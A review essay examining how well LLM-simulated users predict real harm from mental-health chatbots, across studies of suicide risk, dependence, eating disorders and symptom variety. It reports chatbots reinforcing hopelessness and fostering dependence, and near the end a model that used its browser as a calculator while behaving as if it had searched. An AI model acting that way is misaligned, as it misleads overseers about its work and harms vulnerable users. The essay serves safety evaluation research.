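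The researchers paid 27 doctors to check the judge's scores. Each doctor saw a single user message with the chatbot's reply and rated how unsafe the reply was. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with a doctor's (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors didn't agree with each other very well. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, also scored 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely (0.73), but had helped to design the test.

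The doctors rated the simulated users' messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average. However, they did not know which illness the user was supposed to have, so they could judge whether a person might type such a message but not whether the simulated mania resembled real mania. None of the ten who named a specialty was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the simulated users as "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients" and say they built them to stress-test chatbots.

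They also interpret their results as a "risk floor", which suggests that real users face at least this much risk. But they gave 30 invented users equal weight and told each one to push the chatbots, so the results show what these chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier, could be led to say, not how often they fail real users.

The ranking may have another weakness, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in a test where it also played the users. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as both user and judge, Sonnet's score worsened from 1.02 to 1.9. The researchers conclude that Sonnet's lead was real, since the next-best chatbot had scored 3.02. But the 3.02 comes from the original test, and might also have changed with GPT-5 as user and judge.

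A separate test makes Sonnet's lead more credible. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic compared six models on 300 role-played conversations about suicide, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Sonnet 4.5 again scored highest. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than hints of it.

### A reliable judge and a doubtful patient

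VERA-MH uses simulated users to test how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Clinicians at Spring Health, a mental-healthcare company, wrote ten personas that differ in their level of risk and in how openly they talk about it. A judge model then scores whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do.

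*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports obvious problems with the first version. Clinicians rated the simulated users as realistic (4.1 out of 5), though an earlier set had been too forthcoming. The judge was too lenient, and its ratings matched the clinicians' in only 41% to 60% of cases, depending on what it was scoring.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised version on 90 conversations. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 for agreement with one another, and the judge scored 0.81 for agreement with their majority view. The judge's result is strong, though its score is higher partly because a majority view evens out individual mistakes.

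The simulated users did less well. Clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic they were and whether they conveyed the intended level of risk and openness. If they don't convey it, the test can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. For example, a persona might describe a man at high risk of suicide who only hints at it. If the simulator has him announce his plan, the chatbot gets an easier test than intended. If his hints are so faint that even a clinician would miss them, the chatbot may reasonably do nothing. In both cases, the tester doesn't learn how the chatbot responds to hints it could recognize. Mpathic's results suggest that chatbots have the most trouble with people who only hint at their risk.

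Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, call a later version "clinically-validated". That label is fair for the scoring in the version Bentley and colleagues tested, but less fair for the simulated users. Bentley and colleagues also say that updated versions need external validation.

Independent checks would be especially useful because the six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which also uses the test on its own product. Spring Health says it changed the product after VERA-MH revealed a weakness, and it now reports a score of 82 out of 100. The improvement may be real, but a company can also raise its score by tuning a product to its own test without making users much safer. The concept paper warned against reducing safety to a single score.

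### Simulated patients with changing inner states

Two other projects try to simulate a patient's inner state as well as what the patient says. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues simulated 15 people with alcohol use disorder. After each message from an AI therapist, the simulated patient updates ten ratings, such as hopelessness and craving, then writes a reply that fits them. Between weekly sessions, a language model writes an account of the patient's week and decides whether the patient relapsed, dropped out of therapy or attempted suicide.

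The researchers first checked the simulated patients with standard clinical questionnaires. A patient assigned a high level of hopelessness, for example, should score high on a hopelessness questionnaire. Assigned and measured hopelessness had a correlation of 0.97, and the weakest correlation among the ten ratings was 0.61. But each patient's assigned levels were in its prompt, so the check shows that the model can turn a description of a hopeless person into a hopeless person's answers. It does not show that a therapist's remark would raise a real patient's hopelessness as much as it raises a simulated patient's.

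Six professionals and three graduate students then rated 30 sessions, along with the patients' inner states and the accounts of their weeks. Realism averaged 3.77 out of 5. Raters gave their highest scores to the accounts of what happened afterwards (4.27) and their lowest to the statement that the patient could be mistaken for a real one (3.47). Some raters found the language artificial, and one described a session as two AIs stuck in an argument about metaphors.

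The main experiment compared six sources of help over up to four weekly sessions:

| Source of help | Adverse outcomes | Suicides |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with almost no instructions | 217 | 3 |
| Gemini told to use motivational interviewing | 262 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 |
| ChatGPT told to use motivational interviewing | 362 | 1 |
| An official self-help booklet | 489 | 4 |

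Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The sixth source was an AI told to shame its simulated patients. It lost all of them after one session, so these patients do react to gross mistreatment.

The other results are harder to believe. The table covers 150 courses of treatment, 30 from each source, and 13 of them, or nearly 9%, ended in suicide within a month. Belli and colleagues cite 1.5 million suicide attempts in the United States in 2023, about one for every 220 people, and most attempts are not fatal. People with alcohol use disorder are at higher risk, but not by nearly enough to explain a death rate of 9% in a month.

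The booklet's result is also suspicious. Simulated patients who read the booklet, which is from the US government's alcohol research institute, had more than twice as many adverse outcomes as those who talked to ChatGPT. Booklets may be that bad, but the simulator may have treated this one as a therapist who refused to answer. The experiment had no untreated group, so it can't show how many of these patients would have had adverse outcomes that month anyway.

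The transcripts are better evidence than the simulated deaths. In one, a simulated patient compares depression to drowning in a flooded mine, and Character.AI's "Psychologist" discusses how to feel along the walls. Later it accepts that the patient's mind is a "torture machine". Finally, after the patient compares themselves to a broken tool, it tells them they are going to "break again", and the patient then dies by suicide in the simulation.

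Steenstra and colleagues argue that such a failure counts even if the simulated patient is unrealistic. I agree as far as the replies are concerned, but a real patient might have abandoned the metaphor after two messages. The suicide that followed is also only a prediction generated by the simulator.

*SimAI* models a patient's mind as a network. For example, a fear may cause trouble concentrating, while missing work and hearing voices make each other worse. Some connections are hidden at first, and the conversation can activate them. During training, a second model reads a simulated conversation and tries to reconstruct the network behind it. The simulator is rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original.

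Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they said they knew how to treat, and interviewed four simulators playing that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Interviews are a more demanding check than reading single messages. One of the simulators, SimAI, received the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) and resemblance (4.47). One participant praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb", when it played a severely depressed patient. SimAI was less consistent in its role than the best of the other simulators (3.87 compared with 4.47).

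SimAI aims for construct validity, but its training rewards agreement with a network that another model inferred from case reports, and that network could be wrong. SimAI's developers say the ratings do not show that the network matches the processes that drive real patients' behaviour, or that practising on SimAI makes clinicians better with real patients.

The table shows how far each project tested the three links.

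| Test | Does the user resemble a patient? | Are the replies unsafe? | Is a person harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | Doctors found single messages plausible | Doctors checked the judge's scores | Not tested |
| VERA-MH | Clinicians gave mixed ratings | Clinicians agreed closely with the judge | Not tested |
| Steenstra and colleagues | Nine raters found the patients fairly realistic | Language models scored the replies, after a check on made-up crisis examples | Simulated only |
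| *SimAI* | Thirty interviewers found the patient authentic | Scored with a method from expert role-play | Not tested |

### What happened to real users

OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week tell ChatGPT of a suicide plan or intent, according to Bentley and colleagues. This shows how many people could be affected by a bad reply, but not how many received one or were harmed by it. OpenAI also estimates that roughly 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in real conversations break the company's mental-health policy, but that is a share of replies, not of people. Multiplying the two figures would not give the number of suicidal people who got bad advice, because failures may be much more common in conversations about suicide than in other conversations.

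Some of the evidence that people have been harmed comes from lawsuits. In one filed in 2024, a mother alleges that Character.AI contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Several others allege that chatbots encouraged suicidal behaviour and discouraged people from seeking help. These are allegations, and even a complete chat log could not show what the person would have done without the chatbot. But the lawsuits concern real deaths, which researchers cannot observe in tests with simulated users.

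Tests with simulated users have found similar failures. In SIM-VAIL, chatbots reinforced hopeless beliefs and encouraged users to depend on them. In long conversations about delusions, *SimAI* found failures like those psychologists had found by playing the patients themselves.

However, these failures were already known. Østergaard asked in a 2023 paper whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. The mother's lawsuit came a year later. Spring Health released the code for VERA-MH in October 2025, and the other three projects published their results in 2026. SIM-VAIL's designers also wrote the failures they were looking for into the simulated users' instructions. The agreement therefore shows that simulated users can reproduce known failures, but it is weak evidence about whether they would have revealed them in advance.

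A fairer test would check whether a surprising result from the simulation also holds for real people. Steenstra and colleagues were surprised that telling ChatGPT to use motivational interviewing led to more adverse outcomes in their simulation. If people with alcohol problems also did worse when ChatGPT had those instructions, that would be good evidence for the simulator. An AI company could look for signs of this in its own chat logs.

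### Dependence takes weeks

Researchers can study milder forms of emotional dependence in ordinary adults, with safeguards. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 3,534 people in Britain. The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very warm, by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. In one trial, 2,028 people each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

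Some effects of warmth appeared only in the four-week trial. The table shows the difference, in points out of 100, between people who talked to a warm version and those who talked to a cold one.

| What people reported a month later | After one conversation | After four weeks of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 1.3 (could be chance) | 5.8 |
| Believing that AI is really conscious | 0.9 (could be chance) | 4.9 |

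At the end, people could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After four weeks, 44% did so, and the AI's warmth affected their choice. In the single-conversation trial, fewer people said goodbye and warmth made no detectable difference. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

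Over the four weeks, people liked the warm versions less but became more attached to them. They rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People also became sadder each week about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

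Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm AI, and the warmest version put some people off. A test that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would therefore underestimate the effect of moderate warmth. Typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the warmth that produced the most attachment.

A simulated conversation of ten turns can't show any of these changes over time. SIM-VAIL includes users who depend on the chatbot, but they start out that way. One has insecure attachment and asks the chatbot to promise that it won't leave. This is a useful test of whether the chatbot goes along with a user's dependence, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot can make an ordinary person dependent. To show that, a simulated user would have to grow bored with the chatbot while also missing it more, each as much as real people do.

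### Reading about a companion and having one

Another approach is to simulate the conversations but have real people judge them. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write both sides of 2,240 short conversations. In most of them, they told the chatbot to show one kind of companionable behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming to have a relationship with the user. Over 4,000 people in two studies then read some of the conversations and rated the chatbot.

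The readers also rated 70 real conversations, without being told that the others were simulated. In the first study, they rated the simulated chatbots 0.23 points more natural than the real ones on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence that the simulation was realistic, because the readers rated the chatbot's naturalness, not the user's. Also, 30 of the 70 real conversations were between two people, not with a chatbot. Nearly all the rest were posts from a forum for users of the companion app Replika, and only these seemed clearly less natural than the simulated conversations.

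In both studies, companionable behaviour made readers like the chatbots slightly less and trust their competence less. Claiming a relationship with the user, such as by calling them "my darling", had the largest negative effect. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the warm versions of Llama about 5 points out of 100 higher for likeability than the cold ones.

Both results may be correct, because people may enjoy receiving affection that they might find embarrassing to read in a stranger's chat. Some of the simulated chatbots were also extreme, and Kirk and colleagues' participants were less keen on the warmest version too. Anthis and colleagues describe their findings as the views of third parties. A developer who relied on such readers might conclude that warmth puts people off and that a warm chatbot is unlikely to create attachment, even though the people who talked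 to one grew sadder each week to see the conversation end.

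## Which vulnerable people do they miss?

A set of simulated users can include people with depression and still leave out most kinds of depressed people. Patients with the same diagnosis and severity often have different symptoms. One can't sleep and has lost interest in everything, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate. If a simulator always produces roughly the same depressed person, a tester learns little more from a thousand of these simulated users than from one.

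### Two patients with the same score

*The Average Patient* compares simulated patients' answers to eight standard questionnaires with real people's answers. The main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. These two invented patients have the same total:

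| Symptom | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 2 | 3 |
| Low mood | 2 | 0 |
| Poor sleep | 2 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 3 |
| Change in appetite | 2 | 3 |
| Feeling worthless | 2 | 0 |
| Trouble concentrating | 2 | 3 |
| Slowed down or restless | 2 | 3 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

The researchers compared simulated patients only with real respondents who had the same total score. Otherwise, a simulator that exaggerated how ill people were would also report more symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell the exaggeration from a lack of variety.

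Seventeen language models each received a one-line persona, such as a person living with moderately severe depression, and filled in the questionnaire 50 times under each set of instructions. The real answers came from 41,714 adults in a US health survey. At total scores from 15 to 24, real respondents answered "not at all" 10% to 15% of the time, and the models did so 0% to 4.5% of the time. The models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of their responses, compared with 47% to 62% of real people, so nearly all the simulated patients resembled the first patient in the table.

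The responses of two real people with the same total score differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two responses from the same model. Across all the questionnaires, which also covered anxiety, trauma, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and eating disorders, people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models. The models also underreported unusual symptoms. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, they reported fainting spells 21% of the time, compared with 76% for real respondents.

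The models got the severity wrong too. For personas with "mild depression", the median total was 12, but the range for mild depression is 5 to 9. A tester checking how an assistant treats mildly depressed people would mostly be testing it on moderately depressed ones.

Pretending to be a patient doesn't by itself explain the models' uniform answers. The researchers compared the models with 39 healthy students who, in an earlier study, pretended to have had an injury so that they could claim a tuition discount. On a questionnaire about trauma symptoms, these students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. For models playing injured students, this ratio was never above 0.37. However, this is one small study of students, and its evidence that the impostors were indistinguishable from patients is weak.

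### The information budget

Simulated patients can differ from each other for only two reasons. Their personas may contain different information that affects the answers, or the model may happen to choose different answers to the same question. *The Average Patient* expresses this limit as an information budget:

H(answers) ≤ H(persona) + Σ H(answer to question k | persona)

H is entropy, which measures variety in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four has two. The left side is the variety among all the completed questionnaires. The right side is the variety among the personas plus the sum, over all the questions, of the chance variation that remains in each answer once the persona is fixed.

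A persona that names one of four severity levels provides at most two bits of information. Randomness adds little variety, because a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question. The models' answers had 0.29 to 0.73 bits of entropy each, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same total scores. Over nine questions, that is equivalent to 6 to 97 equally likely completed questionnaires for the models and about 1,300 to 12,500 for real people.

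Adding details to a persona can overcome this limit, but only if the details change the symptoms. Running more conversations with the same persona can't overcome it. With a one-line persona, seven of the models typically showed 16% of the variety found among real people. Adding a name, a job and a source of stress raised this to 23%, and reminding the model that depressed people differ raised it to 29%. With 400 different client descriptions from a counselling dataset, only 43% to 68% of the answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people.

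Adding random variation to the answers doesn't solve the problem either. With enough added to make the models' answers vary as much as people's, the symptoms no longer occurred together in the combinations seen in real patients.

### Borrowing a real person's symptoms

A better remedy is to put the missing information into the persona. The researchers gave five models the symptoms of real survey respondents as private background, then asked the simulated patients a fixed set of questions. This restored half to two thirds of the variation in the original profiles. Profiles drawn from a statistical model of the survey also worked, which helps when testers can't use real patients' data.

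The change also made it meaningful to test an AI interviewer that had to work out which symptoms each patient had. Patients with real profiles lacked about 19% of the first eight symptoms, so an interviewer that always reported every symptom would have been right about 81% of the time. The AI interviewer was right about 96% to 98% of the time. Patients with one-line personas had almost every symptom, so always reporting every symptom would have scored just as well as the AI interviewer.

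The same thing can happen in a safety test. Suppose an assistant asks about depression whenever a user mentions feeling sad or worthless. A tester runs it on 200 simulated users with moderately severe depression. All of them mention feeling sad, so the assistant asks about depression every time and scores 100%.

A man with the second patient's symptoms then asks how many sleeping tablets he can take. He is exhausted and no longer enjoys anything, but he doesn't feel sad, so he doesn't mention sadness. The assistant tells him the dose and never asks how he has been. If one in ten real patients at this severity has no low mood, the assistant may fail about a tenth of patients at this severity despite its perfect score. A new version that also asked about sleep and energy would be safer for those without low mood, but the tester would see no reason to release it because it would also score 100%.

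A simulator given a real symptom profile would expose this failure only if it also didn't mention the sadness in ordinary conversation. In their interviews, the researchers asked about every symptom in turn, whereas chatbot users decide what to mention.

Simulated patients also tend to get better at the same speed as one another. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared depressed patients played by seven models with people in recorded conversations. At every point in the first 16 turns, over 40% of the people were still going over the same problems with little reflection. The simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn and soon sounded positive. The recordings came from crowdworkers and actors, so real patients may differ from both. But an assistant could look helpful with simulated patients who would have cheered up anyway, and testing it on them would seldom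 show how it treats somebody who stays stuck.

### Eating disorders without a middle

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models play five women described in published case reports. Each simulated patient described eating-related situations and then filled in a standard questionnaire, on which 6 is the most severe score. The models saw the case histories but not the patients' real scores.

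| Patient's condition | Real score | Average scores from the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 4.91–5.68 |
| Anorexia with bingeing and purging | 4.30 | 4.86–5.97 |
| Binge eating and night eating | 3.60 | 4.52–5.76 |
| Binge eating | 3.49 | 3.98–5.39 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.08–5.37 |

The models played the most severe case fairly accurately but exaggerated the symptoms of the milder ones, a pattern Haase and colleagues call the "missing middle". Answers about dieting varied with the case, but answers about body shape and weight were close to the maximum for all five women, as if anyone with an eating disorder must hate her body. Giving the models a full life history instead of a diagnosis and a few figures made almost no difference. When the models played a healthy person, they scored close to zero, so they weren't reporting symptoms regardless of their instructions.

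A clinical psychologist on the team found the simulated patients' accounts realistic, which again shows that a realistic account proves little. The study did not compare the simulated patients with human actors, who might also exaggerate when playing these patients. It had no male cases because published case reports are mostly about women.

The moderate cases may matter most for a safety test. A woman who purges but seems fairly calm about her weight might ask a chatbot for a quick diet, and nothing in her message would show that she is ill. If a simulator portrays her as extremely distressed about her body, the danger is much easier to notice.

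### Group differences that grow or vanish

Simulators can misrepresent whole groups as well as individuals. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four inexpensive models to fill in an eight-question version of the depression questionnaire as members of 120 groups, defined by combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The simulated answers overstated depression in every group that Keough could check against national data, by 2.8 to 5.5 points out of 24. The errors were smaller when measured against more recent national data, but none disappeared.

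The simulations understated some differences between groups and overstated others. In the national data, Black and Hispanic adults score slightly higher than white adults, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Two of the models shrank these gaps, and the other two flattened or reversed them. But the simulations exaggerated the income gap. In Keough's figures, low-income adults score 2.0 points above high-income adults in the national data and about 4.8 points above them in the simulation. The simulated gap is larger partly because the low-income personas mentioned Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and real people on Medicaid are more depressed. If the real low-income group includes only people on Medicaid, the real gap rises to 3.3 points, still well short of 4.8.

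If a tester used these simulators to check whether an assistant treats rich and poor users equally well, the two simulated groups would differ more in illness than real ones do. The models also gave transgender personas higher depression scores than other personas, but no national data show whether the difference is too large. The same is true of multiracial adults' scores.

Group labels can still help. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of a European survey in which adding the person's country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from about zero to 0.52. It also cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results, some of which found distorted groups. Testers therefore can't know whether a label will help or harm without checking it for the specific group and question.

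### Children and teenagers

The best-measured gap for children is that simulated pupils know too much. Balog and Bakken found that asking for a below-average pupil did not reliably fix this, because one of the two models they tried largely ignored the request. Limiting the simulator's memory worked better. With the two best models, it cut the error in the average score from about 28 percentage points to 3 or 4.

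Even then, the simulated pupils found different questions difficult from real pupils. The correlation between simulated and real pupils' success on each question was only about 0.30 with these models, compared with 0.90 between two separate groups of real pupils. A child who misunderstands a warning about medicine is in more danger than one who misunderstands a story about a dog, so a simulator that makes the right number of mistakes can still miss the dangerous ones.

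There is much less evidence about how children talk to chatbots. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, simulated children aged 6 to 17 by restricting a model's vocabulary, shortening its messages and making its word choice more random. On three measures of language, such as utterance length, the simulated children did not differ significantly from real children in a collection of recorded speech. This is weak evidence that the simulations are realistic, because the tests could have missed real differences, and speaking to a person is different from typing to a chatbot. Murali and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users replicate real children, and say that the large collections of child–AI conversations needed to check this do not exist.

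Other observations suggest that simulated children sound too old. Teachers in a study cited by *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found the simulated pupils' language uniformly too complex. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025), a simulated seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how safe 18 chatbots are for teenagers, using 32,555 simulated conversations based on 106 situations written by clinicians. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks, or 24.9% when they were told that the user was a teenager and that they should put safety first. With those instructions, the chatbots encouraged emotional dependence much less, but they still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where such signs came up.

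Clinicians rated the simulated teenagers "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers checked the messages. Clinicians know how teenagers talk in an appointment, but may know less about what they type to a chatbot in private. The chatbots' bad replies are still worth fixing, but nobody has measured how closely these simulated teenagers match real ones.

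### Older people

Simulators can also reproduce the stereotype that older people are lonely. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared three models with a survey of adults in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In the survey, people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than people aged 65 or over in all four countries, by 0.9 to 1.3 points on a scale from 3 to 9. Mistral Small 4 reversed this difference in three countries and GPT-5.6 Terra in two, mainly because both overstated how lonely older people were.

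The third model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ranked the two age groups correctly everywhere but underestimated how lonely both were. In France and Italy, it underestimated both by nearly the same amount, so the difference between the groups was accurate even though neither average was.

The role-play itself seems to cause some of the error. When Li and colleagues asked Terra to estimate the spread of loneliness scores in each French age group, it put the gap between the groups at 0.95 points, almost the same as the 1.00 in the survey. When it played individuals one at a time, the gap shrank to 0.23 because it made the older people much too lonely. Terra apparently had information about older people's loneliness that it didn't use when playing them.

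A company testing whether a companion chatbot makes lonely people dependent might choose mostly elderly personas and overlook lonely 20-year-olds. Its elderly personas might also be lonelier than most elderly customers. Both problems are likely given the survey results, but the survey doesn't show how older people talk to a chatbot.

The marketing simulation with the coffee-drinking child had the opposite fault with age. Its simulated older people hardly differed from middle-aged ones and rarely mentioned health worries or unfamiliar technology. The researchers noticed this but did not compare their simulation with real customers. Many 70-year-olds are comfortable using a phone, so some of the similarity may be realistic.

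### Second languages and dialects

The shopping study by Seshadri and colleagues found that testing with a standard simulated customer hid how often the assistant failed speakers of African American Vernacular English. The study dealt with refunds and exchanges, so it doesn't show whether dialect also affects advice about health or a crisis.

Simulated users may also fail to make some of the mistakes that people make when writing in a second language. In Spanish, *constipado* means having a cold, so a Spanish speaker might tell an English-language assistant that she is constipated and get advice about laxatives. A simulator told to play a Spanish speaker may add a few grammatical mistakes but still choose the correct English word. This harm is plausible, but the example doesn't show how often it happens.

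Testers have more control over a simulated user's writing when they specify its features than when they use a label such as "non-native speaker". In *Back in Style* (2026), a sociolinguist set the features of eight customers' writing by hand and added rules to stop the model from sounding like an assistant. But a simulated user that follows its specification perfectly is only as realistic as the specification, so somebody still has to compare the specification with what real customers write.

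### Several conditions at once

People often have more than one illness, and advice that suits one can make another worse. For example, counting carbohydrates is sensible for many people with diabetes but could worsen an eating disorder. Each of SIM-VAIL's simulated users has a single vulnerability, so the test can't reveal such conflicts.

There is little direct evidence. One of Haase and colleagues' five patients had both binge-eating disorder and night eating syndrome. All six models overestimated her severity more than that of the patient with binge-eating disorder alone. That would fit the idea that simulators exaggerate combinations, but the two women's histories differed in many other ways that could explain the result.

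*The Average Patient* includes a clinical sample of 2,359 people in rural China who were at least 60 and had both depression and high blood pressure. The models' simulated patients varied 3.2 to 8.2 times less than these real patients. But the personas mentioned neither age nor blood pressure, so the result shows what a tester misses by writing only "depression" in a persona. It doesn't show how well a model would play such a patient if asked to.

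The evidence is better for combinations of social groups. Keough found that the effects of race, gender, income and relationship status on the simulated scores were not simply additive. Correcting for each characteristic separately still left errors of about 0.4 points for particular combinations. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites a similar argument that models portray identity groups unreliably, especially where identities overlap. Illnesses may combine just as unpredictably, but they are not demographic labels, and only data from patients could show whether they do.

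### People who hide their distress

*MedDialBench* (2026) cites research in which 60% to 81% of patients reported withholding relevant medical information from their doctors. Simulated patients usually share such information. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing as one of their most common problems, and *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that developers usually build them to be cooperative and truthful.

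How often simulated patients report suicidal thoughts depends heavily on how their personas are written. In *The Average Patient*, 84% to 100% of simulated patients with one-line personas reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the questionnaire, compared with 42% of real respondents. With the counselling dataset's descriptions, the figure fell to between 0% and 20%. Some of the real respondents may have hidden such thoughts, so the 42% figure may be too low.

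Testers can instruct a simulated user to conceal something. One kind of simulated patient in *ResidencyRL* (2026), a system for training medical AI, has an emergency but plays down the symptoms, blames them on something harmless and resists going to hospital. Mock and colleagues compared different degrees of openness within the same conversation. When a chatbot asked about something the teenager had not mentioned, their software copied the conversation and continued it with different replies, in which the teenager might answer plainly, give some of the details, hint at the truth or deny it.

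The chatbots' failure rates depended less on how much the teenager disclosed than on whether the teenager refused help or argued with a limit. But this comparison includes only conversations in which the chatbot asked about the problem. It leaves out teenagers who hid the problem so well that the chatbot never asked, and they are the most likely to go without help.

Predicting what a particular person will hold back is also difficult. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine models information about 1,000 real people, including their experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, and had the models predict their answers about sharing data with AI systems. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers. People's stated concern about privacy was often a poor guide, since some who said they were worried shared their data anyway. These results only suggest that simulators would struggle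 with concealment, because sharing data is different from admitting to despair.

No published study seems to compare simulated users who hide their distress with real people who hid theirs from a chatbot. This comparison would be hard to make from chat logs alone, because a person who hides distress successfully leaves the same kind of transcript as a person who has none.

### When the scorer doesn't know who is asking

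A test can have the right simulated user and still miss the harm if the judge model is given only the conversation. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who ask how to get in shape for a big event: a healthy 27-year-old runner, and a 17-year-old who has few friends and recently finished treatment for anorexia. Advice to eat fewer calories and lose a pound or two a week may be fine for the runner but dangerous for the teenager.

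To measure the difference, the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability who might ask such questions. A judge model then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with each profile. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable people, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For people with low vulnerability, they scored slightly higher than they had without a profile.

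The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the person to the question. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable people rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score that a judge without the profile gave. Adding the facts that professionals considered most important worked no better than adding those that users said they would mention, mostly because the two lists were nearly the same. However, what people say they would disclose may differ from what they type.

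No experts checked the judge's scores, which is the study's main weakness. The judge may have marked answers down because a profile sounded worrying, even when the advice was suitable. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, though scores fell with all three assistants and in both subjects.

A judge given the whole profile can also penalize an assistant for ignoring facts it never received. The assistant wasn't told that the 17-year-old had been treated for anorexia, but it could have asked about her age and health before suggesting that she eat less. A marking scheme that gives credit for such questions would distinguish an assistant that had no chance to detect the danger from one that didn't check for it.

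## What evidence would show that simulated users predict real outcomes?

Researchers who already know how real people behaved can adjust a simulator until its users behave the same way. A match reached this way is weak evidence that the simulator will predict how people behave with an assistant no real person has used yet. Stronger evidence would come from recording the simulator's forecasts before finding out what happens to real users. Nobody seems to have done this for harm to users, but Bean and colleagues' medical trial and PRISM-X come close, since both gave real and simulated people the same assistants.

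### The decisive study, step by step

Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant wants to use simulated patients to decide which changes to release. It first has to define what the simulation should predict. The harm could be that a patient stops or cuts down a prescribed medicine within two weeks without asking a doctor or pharmacist. The population could be people over 55 who take daily tablets and already use the assistant. The decision rule could be to reject any change that raises the share of patients harmed by more than 2 percentage points. If the company defined the harm only as "worse health", it could search the results afterwards for a measure on which real and simulated patients happened to agree.

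The company then freezes the simulator, including its model, prompt, personas and marking scheme, and files its forecast for each change with an outsider. OpenAI did something similar in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, its researchers registered forecasts of how often the model would misbehave in 20 ways. They improved their method after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two errors in the figures used to check the forecasts. Both errors had made the method look better than it was, and because the earlier forecasts were on record, readers can see how much the corrections mattered.

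OpenAI made its forecasts by regenerating replies in real conversations. The forecasts concerned what the assistant wrote, not what happened to people, but they still show what can be learned from recording a forecast. Over three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the method predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts got seven right. The method's estimates of the rates themselves were less reliable. It forecast that replies encouraging emotional reliance would fall slightly from the previous model's 12.6 per 100,000 to 10.6, but the real rate was 32.1. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

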